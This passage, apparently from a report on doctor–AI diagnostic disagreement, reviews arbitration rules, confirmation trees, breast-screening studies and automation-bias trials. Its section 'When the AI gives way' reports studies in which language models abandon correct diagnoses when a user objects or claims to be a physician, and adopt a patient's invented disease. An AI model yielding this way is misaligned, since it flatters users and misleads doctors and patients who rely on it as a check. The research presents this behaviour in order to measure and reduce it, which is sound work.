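The doctor has already said that a normal ultrasound today would lower their estimate of the probability of heart failure from 54% to 15%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.15. If the agent accepts that ratio, a normal result would lower its own estimate from 33% to 7%. If they also agree on a ratio of 5 for an abnormal result, that result would raise the doctor's estimate to 85% and the agent's to 71%. Either result would leave them agreeing on whether heart failure is likely, although they started 21 points apart. They should agree on the ratios before the test, because afterwards each could find a reason to discount an unwelcome result.

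In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026) asked 61 UK consultant cardiologists what they would do if an AI tool contradicted them about coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. The most common answer was to order more tests. Other common answers were to consult a colleague or review the patient's wider record, and only a few would do nothing.

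The cardiologists also stated how sure they would have to be of their own diagnosis to take no further action. The average was 69% when they had diagnosed the disease and the AI had not, and 65% when only the AI had found it. Taken literally, the second figure is worryingly low, because a cardiologist who is 65% sure that a patient is healthy is accepting a 35% chance of disease, and the AI's contrary opinion should raise that chance further. But the cases were hypothetical, and the respondents, a paid convenience sample, may not have meant their percentages as probabilities. Cardiologists with more confidence in AI said they would have to be surer of their own diagnosis to ignore the AI's. Each step up a five-point scale of confidence in AI added about eight percentage points, though this was statistically significant only when the cardiologist had found disease and the AI had not.

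Mahdavi and colleagues also examined 854 patients from a trial of EchoGo Pro, an AI system that reads ultrasound scans of the heart under stress. The system and the cardiologists agreed on 512 patients and disagreed on 113. The system rejected another 222 scans because of poor image quality, whereas cardiologists found only ten inconclusive. Letting this AI decide would therefore leave a quarter of the patients without an answer. Disagreements were more common among patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or known coronary disease. The researchers think this is because the system receives only images, while cardiologists also know the patient's history. If so, many of these disagreements come from missing findings, and sharing those findings would be better than choosing one reading over the other.

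One cautious rule is to treat a patient as positive if either side suspects disease. In these data it would have raised the number of positive diagnoses from 153 to 189, or from 17.9% to 22.1% of patients. It is unclear from these figures how many of the additional 36 had the disease. The researchers estimate that a rise of one percentage point in false positives across the UK's 61,000 annual scans would lead to about 610 unnecessary investigations, costing £1.4 million.

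Acting on an alarm from either the doctor or the AI is less favourable when a disease is rare. In the earlier example, the disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm in 1% of healthy people. If their errors are independent, acting on either one's alarm detects 91% of cases but almost doubles the false alarms. Among 100,000 people, this means 21 more detected cases and about 990 more false alarms than relying on just one of them. This may be worthwhile if the next step is a blood test, but probably not if it is surgery.

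For the breathless woman, the safer action is fairly clear. Replacing the nitrofurantoin while they wait for the ultrasound does little harm if she has heart failure, and may protect her lungs if she doesn't. Neither action is clearly safer for the patient with a lung clot and a history of bleeding, because treating her and leaving her untreated are both dangerous. Acting on two diagnoses at once can also make it harder to tell which is correct. If the breathless woman stops the nitrofurantoin, starts a diuretic and improves, nobody will know which change helped.

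### The rule of disagreement

The best-known proposal for arbitration, the rule of disagreement, comes from a philosophy paper, Kempt and Nagel's *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2021). Under this rule, the physician in charge must seek a second opinion from another physician if an autonomous diagnostic AI contradicts them, but doesn't have to do anything further if the AI agrees.

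Their argument rests on three premises:

1. Disagreement creates a burden of justification. A physician whose colleague reaches the same diagnosis has good grounds for it, but one whose colleague disagrees must explain why they accept or reject the other view.
2. Two physicians can meet this burden by exchanging reasons. They are peers, with similar training and the same evidence, so each should become less confident when the other disagrees.
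3. An AI can't take part in that exchange. It finds correlations in data and doesn't respond to a physician's reasons. Changing its settings until it gives an acceptable answer would only confirm what the physician already believed.

The physician therefore can neither ignore the AI's opinion nor argue with it. Kempt and Nagel compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a dissenting diagnosis and then dies before anyone can discuss it. They argue that the first physician should not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than their rule. It suggests that the physician must justify the final diagnosis themselves, but a new test could provide that justification just as well as another physician could.

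The third premise is also outdated, because a current agent can give reasons, point to lines in the record and change its answer after an objection. Discussion with it is still a weaker check than discussion with a colleague, since its stated reasons may not be what produced the answer, and it may give way simply because the doctor insists. It makes sense for the doctor and the agent to talk first, and to consult the second physician only if they still disagree.

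Karin Jongsma and Martin Sand disputed the first premise in a reply, *Agree to disagree* (2022), and later developed the objection with Giorgia Pozzi. A doctor and an AI can agree for different reasons and both be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues argue that if nobody knows in advance whether the doctor or the AI is right, it is unwarranted to demand an explanation only when the two disagree.

Agreements need justification too, but not necessarily as much effort as disagreements. In the 100-case example, with independent assessments, only two of the 70 agreements were wrong, while the doctor was wrong in 23 of the 30 disagreements, so a second physician's time is much better spent on the disagreements. But when the AI had seen the doctor's answer first, 14 agreements were wrong, and a rule of referring only disagreements would have missed them all. The rule therefore depends on the first two assessments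 being independent. A clinic could test that independence by also sending a random sample of agreements, perhaps one in 20, to a second physician.

Pozzi and colleagues also have practical objections to consulting a second physician. A patient with a clot in the lung needs prompt treatment, and waiting for another physician may cause harm. The second physician may recommend a third treatment, adding another disagreement. Even if the two physicians agree, they may share the same human biases, and their disagreement with the AI remains. Pozzi and colleagues would first ask what kind of disagreement it is, because one caused by a missing finding or a question about the patient's values doesn't need an arbitrator.

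Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that a clinic gives up much of the time the AI could save, because the physician always has to make a diagnosis first, and that physicians may skip this step and rely on the AI. Where no doctor is available, Kempt and Nagel accept that the need for some medical care outweighs their worries about responsibility.

### Letting a second person break the tie

The hybrid confirmation tree studied by Berger and colleagues resembles the rule of disagreement, but involves no discussion. When the first person and the AI disagree, a second person breaks the tie by judging the case without seeing the AI's answer. For a yes-or-no question, this amounts to a majority vote that stops as soon as two of the three agree.

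An earlier paper by largely the same researchers, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), found that the procedure is at least as accurate as a majority vote among people, and cheaper, provided the AI is as accurate as they are. This holds even when the AI and the people tend to make the same mistakes. If errors are independent, people are right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *m*, the accuracy of the tree is

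*pm* + *p*²(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*mp*

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases in which the AI is wrong but both people are right, and the third covers cases in which the first person is wrong but the AI and the tie-breaker are right. If doctors are right 75% of the time and the AI is right 87% of the time, the tree is right in about 89% of cases.

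Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten data sets from published experiments, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. In two data sets dermatologists judged skin lesions, and in two others doctors classified growths filmed during colonoscopies. In the other six, people judged beer reviews, book reviews, hotel reviews, news headlines or possible deepfake videos, or predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI systems were older than today's and included simple statistical models, image classifiers and ChatGPT 3.5. Their accuracy ranged from 52% to 87%.

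In all ten data sets, the tree was more accurate than people who received AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled advantage of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The tree used more human judgements per case, from 1.20 for expert colonoscopists to 1.49 for hotel reviews, compared with one for a person with AI advice.

Four of the data sets also included people who saw explanations from the AI, in 16 different versions. The tree did better than 11 of these, about as well as two and worse than three. Seven of the 11 better results are weaker evidence for the tree, because in three of them people had seen an explanation but not the AI's answer, and in another four the probability that the tree's lead exceeded one percentage point was barely above one-half. The result for dermatologists is more convincing, since explanations did not improve on plain AI advice and the tree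 gained about three points. All three worse results came from the hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so a tie-breaker was practically guessing and would reject many of the AI's correct answers.

When the AI was correct, tie-breakers sided with it in 71% of disputes, while people who received its advice switched to its answer in only 34%. But when the AI was wrong, tie-breakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. Across all cases in which the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A hospital most concerned about rare but dangerous AI mistakes might reasonably give less weight to average accuracy.

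How well the tree performs depends heavily on the tie-breaker's accuracy. Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their unaided accuracy. With a tie-breaker from the top third, the tree outperformed AI advice by 17 points when the first person was from the bottom third, and by 5.6 points when the first person was also from the top third. With a tie-breaker from the bottom third, the tree did one to three points worse than AI advice. The researchers therefore suggest using senior staff as tie-breakers, who would see only the disputed cases.

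The researchers combined answers that people had already given alone, using every possible pair of people, so nobody in the study broke a tie. A real arbitrator would know that the case was disputed and might look harder at it or become more cautious.

### How good the arbitrator has to be

The 100-case example shows when arbitration beats simply following the AI. The doctor and the AI were both right in 68 cases, and exactly one of them was right in 26. If a second clinician settles those 26 disagreements correctly with probability *q*, the accuracy is

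68 + 26*q*

The AI alone scores 87, so arbitration does better only if *q* exceeds 19/26, or about 0.73.

| Probability that the arbitrator is right (*q*) | Cases solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 83.6 |
| 0.73 | 87 |
| 0.8 | 88.8 |
| 1 | 94 |

An arbitrator with a *q* of 0.6 adds almost nine cases to the first doctor's 75, but the total is still more than three below the AI's. Even with a *q* of 0.8, the total is less than two above the AI's. The tie-breakers in the study would not have reached the threshold. If they sided with a correct AI 71% of the time and rejected a wrong one 47% of the time, they would settle about 17 of the 26 disputes correctly, which is a *q* of 0.65. The total would be 85, five more than the pair would score at the switching rates of people who received advice, but two fewer than the AI alone.

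In the study itself, the AI and the tie-breakers were each right in about 62% of the disputes, according to its rounded averages. The tree would have been about as accurate as the AI alone on average, although the comparison varied between data sets. The study is good evidence that arbitration works better than advice, but much weaker evidence that it works better than an accurate AI alone.

A clinician's general accuracy is a poor estimate of *q*, because the arbitrator sees only the cases on which the first two disagreed, and these are probably harder than most. The required *q* also rises as the AI improves. With the improved AI from the earlier example, *q* would have to exceed 22/25, or 0.88.

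An arbitrator can't correct a mistake that both sides agree on. The doctor and the AI were both wrong in six cases. If the question is whether a patient has a disease, two wrong answers must be the same, so none of the six reaches the arbitrator, and even a perfect one can't get more than 94 cases right. An arbitrator might do slightly better if the question is which disease the patient has. In the earlier version of the example, the doctor and the AI named different wrong diseases in four of the six cases. Those four would reach the arbitrator, who might diagnose them correctly if the rules allow an answer that neither side gave. The other two would not reach the arbitrator because both sides named the same wrong disease.

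### Arbitration in breast screening

The largest body of evidence on arbitration comes from breast screening, because many programmes already have two people read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). If the readers disagree about whether to recall the woman for more tests, one or more radiologists decide. Researchers can therefore study what happens when an AI replaces one of the readers.

Replacing the second human reader with AI saves readers' time but creates more disputes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated that it would cut human screening reads by 46%, from 249,916 to 133,943, but increase arbitration reads by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. If one arbitration read counts as five ordinary reads, as it does in the study's totals, readers' work still falls by 32%. At sites that arbitrate only disagreements, the cancer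 detection rate rose from 8.5 to 10.2 per 1,000. But a person and the AI together missed 40 cancers that two human readers had found.

The AI's place in the procedure also seems to matter. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* simulated three arrangements on 249,402 mammograms. Replacing the first reader with the AI produced no clear change in accuracy but raised the arbitration rate by about one percentage point. Replacing the second reader lowered sensitivity, the share of cancers found, by 1.6 points and raised arbitration by 1.2. Replacing both readers, but only for women the AI rated at low or high risk, raised sensitivity by 1.3 points and lowered arbitration by 0.9. Dividing the cases between the AI and the readers therefore did better than replacing one reader on every case.

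Most of these studies use old records, which can't show how an arbitrator would have responded to the AI. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* used the original arbitrator's decision where there was one. Where there was none, because both human readers had agreed, it used the second reader's opinion. So if the AI flagged a cancer that both readers had missed and no arbitrator had reviewed the case, the simulation always rejected the AI's finding, even though these were the disagreements in which the AI could have helped most.

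*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* avoided this problem by having people arbitrate. The study covered 50,000 women from two British National Health Service centres, and 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases in their usual way. With the AI as second reader, the final decisions were not meaningfully worse than those of two human readers, within a margin of 5%, and the workload was lower. The arbitrators rejected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancer was found at or before their next screening.

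These arbitrators faced the same difficulty as the tie-breakers in the confirmation tree. When an AI detects something that people can't see, a human arbitrator tends to side with the human reader. The researchers hope that better explanations will help, but the weak results for heatmaps elsewhere give reason to doubt this. A programme could also take the safer action, for instance by inviting a woman back early if the AI is very confident and the arbitrator sees nothing.

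### Choosing a rule from past cases

A clinic that keeps locked assessments can use them to choose its rule for settling disagreements. It needs to know how accurate the person and the agent each are, and how often only one of them is right. The second figure measures error complementarity, and the two figures together define four zones. The table gives an invented example of each zone, with counts per 100 cases.

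| Zone | Only the doctor right | Only the AI right | *q* needed to beat the better side | Most that arbitration can add | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, different errors | 13 | 13 | 0.50 | 13 | Arbitrate |
| Equal accuracy, shared errors | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | Seek new evidence |
| AI better, doctor catches some mistakes | 7 | 19 | 0.73 | 7 | Scrutinise the AI's answer |
| AI much better, doctor catches few mistakes | 3 | 22 | 0.88 | 3 | Defer to the AI |

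In the first zone, using any arbitrator who does better than a coin toss gives better results than the doctor or the AI alone. In the second, the doctor and the AI rarely disagree and most mistakes occur in cases where they agree, so another test or a check on a sample of those cases would help more than an arbitrator. In the third, the doctor checks the AI's sources and overrules it only for a mistake the doctor can name. Arbitration is worthwhile there only if the arbitrator is strong. In the fourth, even a specialist arbitrator may do more harm than good, and the doctor's main task is to make sure the AI has all the findings. If the doctor is the stronger side, the same reasoning applies with the roles reversed.

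The boundaries are less precise than they look in the table. If the doctor alone was right in seven of 100 past cases, the true rate could easily be from 3% to 14%, which covers the last two zones. A clinic would need several hundred cases of the same kind to tell which zone it is in, and a new version of the AI could move the clinic into a different one.

Some radiologists would avoid many of these disputes by dividing the work. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes three models proposed by Pranav Rajpurkar and his co-author: AI-First, Doctor-First and Case Allocation. A trauma centre might use AI-First for overnight chest X-rays and Doctor-First when teaching trainees. Under Case Allocation, an AI screening system could clear normal results by itself. Rajpurkar argues that radiologists are now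 too afraid of AI to trust it fully and too reliant on it to ignore it, and that clear roles would end this. But if only the AI reads a scan, nobody can disagree when it makes a mistake. The hospital would still need a radiologist to read a random sample of the cleared scans without seeing the AI's results.

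## Recognising and reducing deference

How often a clinic's doctors end up agreeing with an AI agent does not by itself show whether they weigh its answers or simply adopt them. Suppose the AI is wrong on five of 100 cases, and two doctors each end up agreeing with it on 95. The first doctor overrules its five wrong answers and gets all 100 cases right. The second accepts those five wrong answers, overrules five correct ones, and gets 90 right.

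A high rate of agreement may also mean that the doctor would have given the same answers without the AI. A low rate is no more reassuring, because the doctor may be ignoring good advice.

### Measuring reliance

To tell these doctors apart, a clinic needs four facts about each case: the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer, the doctor's final answer and the correct diagnosis. It can then calculate two switch rates. The first is how often doctors switch to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Any shortfall from 100% is under-reliance. The second rate measures over-reliance, which is how often doctors switch to the AI's answer when they initially disagreed with it and it was wrong.

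A doctor who can tell good advice from bad switches to the AI's answer much more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Both switch rates are high for a doctor who always defers and low for one who always ignores the AI.

Studies also count how many initial errors people corrected and how many right answers they changed to wrong ones. These counts show the effect on the diagnoses, but they depend heavily on the AI's accuracy. If the AI is rarely wrong, it will seldom lead people away from a right answer, so a low count of right answers changed to wrong ones doesn't show that people would resist bad advice.

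### 1,300 readings of ear images

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports most of these counts for 13 clinicians in South Korea. The clinicians judged whether each of 100 eardrum photographs showed chronic infection with a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they judged the same photographs in a new order, with an AI's answer beside each one. The AI, an image classifier, gave no confidence level or explanation. On its own it was right on 95 of the 100 images.

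| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 300 | 500 | 500 | 1,300 |
| First answer differed from the AI's | 76 | 187 | 236 | 499 |
| Adopted the AI's answer | 50 | 157 | 188 | 395 |
| Adopted it and ended right | 48 | 152 | 179 | 379 |
| Rejected the AI's answer | 26 | 30 | 48 | 104 |
| Rejected it and ended right | 11 | 14 | 8 | 33 |
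| Initial errors corrected | 48 | 155 | 181 | 384 |
| Right answers lost | 15 | 11 | 20 | 46 |

The clinicians' accuracy rose from 64% to 90%, still five percentage points below that of the AI alone. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 79% of the time. The final diagnosis was correct in 96% of the cases where they adopted the AI's answer, but in only 32% of those where they rejected it.

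The paper doesn't report switch rates by who was right, but its counts allow close estimates. When clinicians disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer about 85% of the time if it was right and about 30% of the time if it was wrong. The AI was right in 1,235 readings (95 images times 13 clinicians). The clinicians' first answers were right in 833 readings overall. The AI was wrong in 41 to 46 of those 833, and the clinicians changed 13 of these right answers to wrong ones and kept 28 to 33. (The range comes from five corrected errors that did not involve adopting the AI's answer.) Both were right in the other 787 to 792, which leaves 443 to 448 readings in which the AI was right and the clinician was wrong at first. Clinicians adopted the AI's answer in 379 of these. They disagreed with a wrong answer from the AI in 51 to 56 readings and adopted it in 16.

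So the clinicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They were much more likely to follow a correct AI than the people in the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, who switched only 34% of the time. They were slightly worse at resisting a wrong AI, keeping about 70% of their right answers, compared with 80% in those datasets.

Under-reliance nevertheless led to more errors than over-reliance, because the AI was so often right. They turned down 64 to 69 correct answers and adopted 16 wrong ones. They were nearly five times as likely to keep their own answer when they were right as when they were wrong, but they would have needed a ratio of about ten to beat an AI this accurate. Junior residents, who gained most from the AI, were also the worst at judging when to overrule it. Only 17% of their rejections ended in a correct diagnosis, compared with 45% for the other two groups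 combined.

Deference to the AI could explain at most 13 of the 46 lost answers. In the other 33, the clinician's first answer had matched the AI's, so the clinician moved away from an answer that the AI supported. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 losses to ordinary variation between two readings three months apart. The same variation must also have corrected some errors by chance, so not all 384 corrections were due to the AI. We can't tell how many were, because the study had no group that read the images twice without AI.

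The estimate of over-reliance is also uncertain, because the AI was wrong on only five images and a different five might have misled more or fewer people. The researchers used only images on which two specialists agreed, which probably excluded many of the hardest ones.

The counts also don't show why clinicians switched their answers. The median clinician spent three seconds on each image in both sessions. Some may have copied the AI, while others may have looked again and noticed what they had missed. Both behaviours produce good scores when an AI is right 95% of the time, so distinguishing them requires many more cases in which the AI is wrong.

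### Advice with planted errors

Researchers can create such cases by planting errors in the advice. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

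Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did harm only in the three vignettes that contained them, the loss on those was about 28 points. Physicians with flawed advice put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those with error-free advice. They did worse even though using the AI was optional. About 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

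The trial had no group without AI, however. Part of the gap may exist because the physicians with error-free advice had useful help on all six vignettes, while the others had it on only three. The result shows that bad advice is much worse than good advice, but not how much worse it is than no advice, so we can't tell how many right answers the physicians gave up.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors learn to distrust a faulty AI by seeing how patients fare. In two experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups, so the labels were meaningless.

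| | Drug works (105 physicians) | Drug is useless (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness in "highly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness in "less sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 51 | 47.2 |
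| Correct judgement for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians' treatment choices probably helped to hide the fact that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, at the average treatment rates, a physician would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and about 14 of the others. The labels would have appeared to work, but only because the physician had given the second group less of a drug that helped everyone. To find the mistake, the physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, 70% of whom recovered in both.

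These results suggest that feedback may not teach people when to trust an AI. The physicians had immediate feedback on every patient and still didn't learn this. Feedback on diagnoses can also mislead. If a clinic follows up only the cases in which a doctor overruled the AI, it won't discover the mistakes that the doctor and the AI shared.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been a sensible response to an unfamiliar disease, especially since nobody had told the physicians whether the AI had passed any tests. The experiments also concerned treatment decisions and had no group without labels. An earlier experiment by the same team found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels that were not explicitly attributed to AI, so people may trust labels in general. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of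 this system's reliability predicted how often they treated each group, so a clinic's survey of whether doctors trust an AI is a poor substitute for measuring what they do.

### Warning signals

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, reports a trial that randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to two groups. All of them diagnosed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors planted for the trial. One group also saw two cues meant to reduce deference: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

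According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software used the average to set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%. A standard warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

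The interval is wide enough to include a trivial benefit. Because the same physicians saw both cues, nobody can tell whether the light or the accuracy figure helped them.

The light also moves some of the doctor's trust from the model that gives the advice to the models that rate it. This helps only if the raters notice the adviser's mistakes, and one of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which was judging advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Planted errors may also make the method look better than it is, because a capable model might spot them easily. A mistake that a model makes unprompted is more likely to be one that other models share, as Zöller and colleagues found when they compared wrong diagnoses from different models.

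Suppose, with invented numbers, that the advice is wrong in 10% of cases and the light turns red for 20% of correct advice. If it also turns red for 80% of wrong advice, the advice is wrong 31% of the time after a red light and 3% of the time otherwise. If the models share most of their blind spots and the light catches only 30% of natural errors, those figures become 14% and 9%. Any other colour would then barely lower the chance of error from the original 10%, although a doctor might well find it reassuring.

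### Committing first, waiting and training

Another remedy is to withhold the AI's answer until the person has recorded their own. In *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues call this inhibition, because it deliberately adds friction to the use of AI. They compared several procedures in four user studies of medical images and heart tracings. In a procedure they call displacement, which works much like the hybrid confirmation tree, people never see the AI's answer.

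Displacement gave the highest accuracy on MRI scans (87%), X-rays (89%) and endoscopy (85%), while showing the AI's answer alongside the case gave the highest accuracy on heart tracings (82%). Committing first was not the best method for any of the four. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, it also failed to protect people from an AI that was getting worse.

Making doctors wait, say, 30 seconds before they see the AI's answer would give them time to think. But unless they also record their own answer first, their switch rate can't be calculated.

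The evidence for training is weaker than its popularity suggests. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The students who improved and those who got worse both reported more influence from the AI than those whose accuracy stayed the same, so students could not judge from feeling influenced whether the AI had helped them. All the physicians in both trials by Qazi and colleagues had also received AI training. None of these studies included an untrained group, so training may have reduced the harm, but it did not remove it. Hayden and colleagues recommend teacher-led discussion after practice cases, which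 could at least show students which of their changes were mistakes.

Every remedy has drawbacks. Committing to an answer first may add about a minute to a case, and the veterinary radiologists who had to do it found the AI less useful. Discussing a decision point by point takes far longer. A traffic light takes only a moment to read, but it can give many false alarms. Even with the better light in the example above, about a quarter of recommendations would be marked red, and roughly seven in ten of those would be correct. Doctors who keep finding nothing wrong after a red light will probably stop checking.

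### When the AI gives way

An AI agent can also defer. It may anchor on a diagnosis the doctor has already given, as GPT-4 did in the trial by Everett and colleagues. It may also reach the right answer independently and then drop it when the doctor objects.

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, measured how often this happens in 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They took 500 health questions with verified answers and prepared a plausible false claim for each, which a physician checked. In half of the trials, the false claim came with the question. In the other half, the model answered first, and the user then objected with the false claim. The researchers counted these conversations only if the first answer was correct, so each failure meant that the model had abandoned a correct answer.

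Models gave up a correct answer in 6.99% of the challenges. They endorsed the false claim in 2.53% of trials in which it came with the question. The models differed widely, with rates after a challenge ranging from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. (GPT-OSS-120B also judged all the answers, including its own, although its verdicts agreed closely with those of human raters on a sample of 480.)

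Models gave way more often when the user claimed to be a physician (9.0% of challenges) than a layperson (5.1%). Every claim in this experiment was false, and a model that checks a physician's diagnosis has to be able to say when it is wrong, even though a physician's word usually deserves more weight. Invented sources made a false claim more persuasive when it came with the question but, unexpectedly, less persuasive when it challenged the model's first answer. Models gave way to 8.7% of challenges without any evidence and 5.7% of those that cited several fake sources. The models' written reasoning contained more scrutiny of the fake evidence when it came after their first answer. A doctor who just insists may therefore change a model's answer more easily than one who cites evidence it can examine.

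The researchers also gave the models the verified answer in the standing instructions, but this reduced the rate after a challenge only from 7.8% to 6.3%. A model can thus be given the right answer, repeat it correctly and still abandon it when challenged.

Losses can be far higher when a case is hard and the objection is plausible. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. After a model had chosen a diagnosis, a simulated clinician argued for a different one. The researchers defined corrigibility as the share of wrong diagnoses that a model corrected when the clinician argued for the right one, and resilience as the share of right diagnoses that it kept when the clinician argued for a wrong one. Both measures are needed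 because a model that never changed its diagnosis would have perfect resilience but would correct no errors.

The table gives results for three of the configurations. Newer models have since overtaken all three. The last column applies the results to the 100-case example, in which the doctor was right in 7 of the 26 disagreements where one side was right. So before the model responds, a doctor who objects has a 27% chance of being right.

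| Model | Corrected its wrong diagnosis | Abandoned its right diagnosis | Chance that the doctor is right once the model gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 28% |
| GPT-5 with no extra reasoning | 86% | 46% | 41% |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 26% | 6% | 61% |

GPT-4o gave way almost every time, so the doctor was only one percentage point more likely to be right when it agreed. A partner that yields therefore can't serve as a check. If the doctor objects in all 26 disagreements and the AI always concedes, the pair scores 75, the same as the doctor alone. The doctor may also come away more confident, because they seem to have persuaded an expert.

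GPT-5 with more reasoning rarely changed its answer when challenged, so a concession from it was useful evidence that the doctor was right. But it also rejected about three-quarters of the correct objections. When it rejected an objection, the doctor's chance of being right fell only from 27% to 22%, which is a weak reason for the doctor to back down. Lopez and colleagues suggest that if a model changes its answer easily, the doctor should get an independent list of diagnoses from it before telling it anything. They suggest using one that rarely does as a separate second opinion instead of a partner for discussion.

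The main remedy they tested against these challenges was giving the model more time to reason. In the GPT-5 family, more reasoning time reduced both harmful concessions and useful corrections. They also compared objections with and without supporting reasons. The effect depended on the model, so no single way of wording an objection will suit every agent. GPT-5 with no extra reasoning abandoned 46% of its correct answers when the clinician gave reasons and 17% when the clinician gave none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 43% with reasons and 74% without.

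Two other remedies have been promising only in a different test, in which the model read a clinician's misleading notes before giving its first answer. The first adds a statement that the clinician was unsure, which recovered the accuracy GPT-5 had lost to such notes. The second runs the model 20 times and keeps only the next steps that appear in more than half of the runs. This cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that models repeated from 32% to 5%, averaged over all 21 configurations, but kept only 73% of the helpful suggestions from expert clinicians. Neither remedy has been shown to stop a model from dropping a right answer during an argument.

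A model that corrects its answer after a user objects may only be complying. *EchoBench* (2025) tests for this in models that interpret medical images by challenging a wrong answer in three stages. The user first expresses mild doubt, then says firmly that the answer is wrong, and finally supplies the right one. A model that corrects itself at the first stage has to find the right answer by itself, but one that does so only at the last stage may be copying the user. In these tests, success at correction depended more on a model's medical knowledge than on its tendency to agree.

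The pressure can also come from the patient. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests nine models in conversations with simulated patients who hold beliefs about their own illness. In one illustration, Gemma-3-27B ranked the correct diagnosis first, then replaced it within one turn with "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had invented. An agent that has talked to the patient before the doctor arrives may therefore pass on the patient's guess as its own conclusion.

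### Whether the skill to check survives

A doctor who relies on an AI every day may lose the ability to notice its mistakes. Cabitza and colleagues list skill erosion among the long-term risks of AI, and Yi and colleagues warn that habitual use during training may affect how independent diagnostic skills develop, but neither study measured these effects.

The best-known direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI regularly. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so differences in patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall. It also covered only the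 skill of spotting growths on a screen, and the skill of reasoning through a case may not fade in the same way or at the same speed.

People may lose confidence before they lose skill, as they did in the heart-sound experiment, though a single session can't show what happens over years. The AI's design probably matters too, since the Chinese medical students whose AI had only asked them to explain their reasoning did better when they later worked without it than those who had never had AI.

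Even a modest loss of skill would weaken the doctor's check on the AI. Suppose that, through lack of practice, the doctor in the 100-case example began to miss three of the seven cases that only the doctor gets right. The pair could then outperform the AI by at most four cases instead of seven, and the doctor would have to be even more selective about overruling it. Reading a date or opening a source takes less diagnostic skill, so the doctor should remain able to do those checks for longer.

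### A short audit

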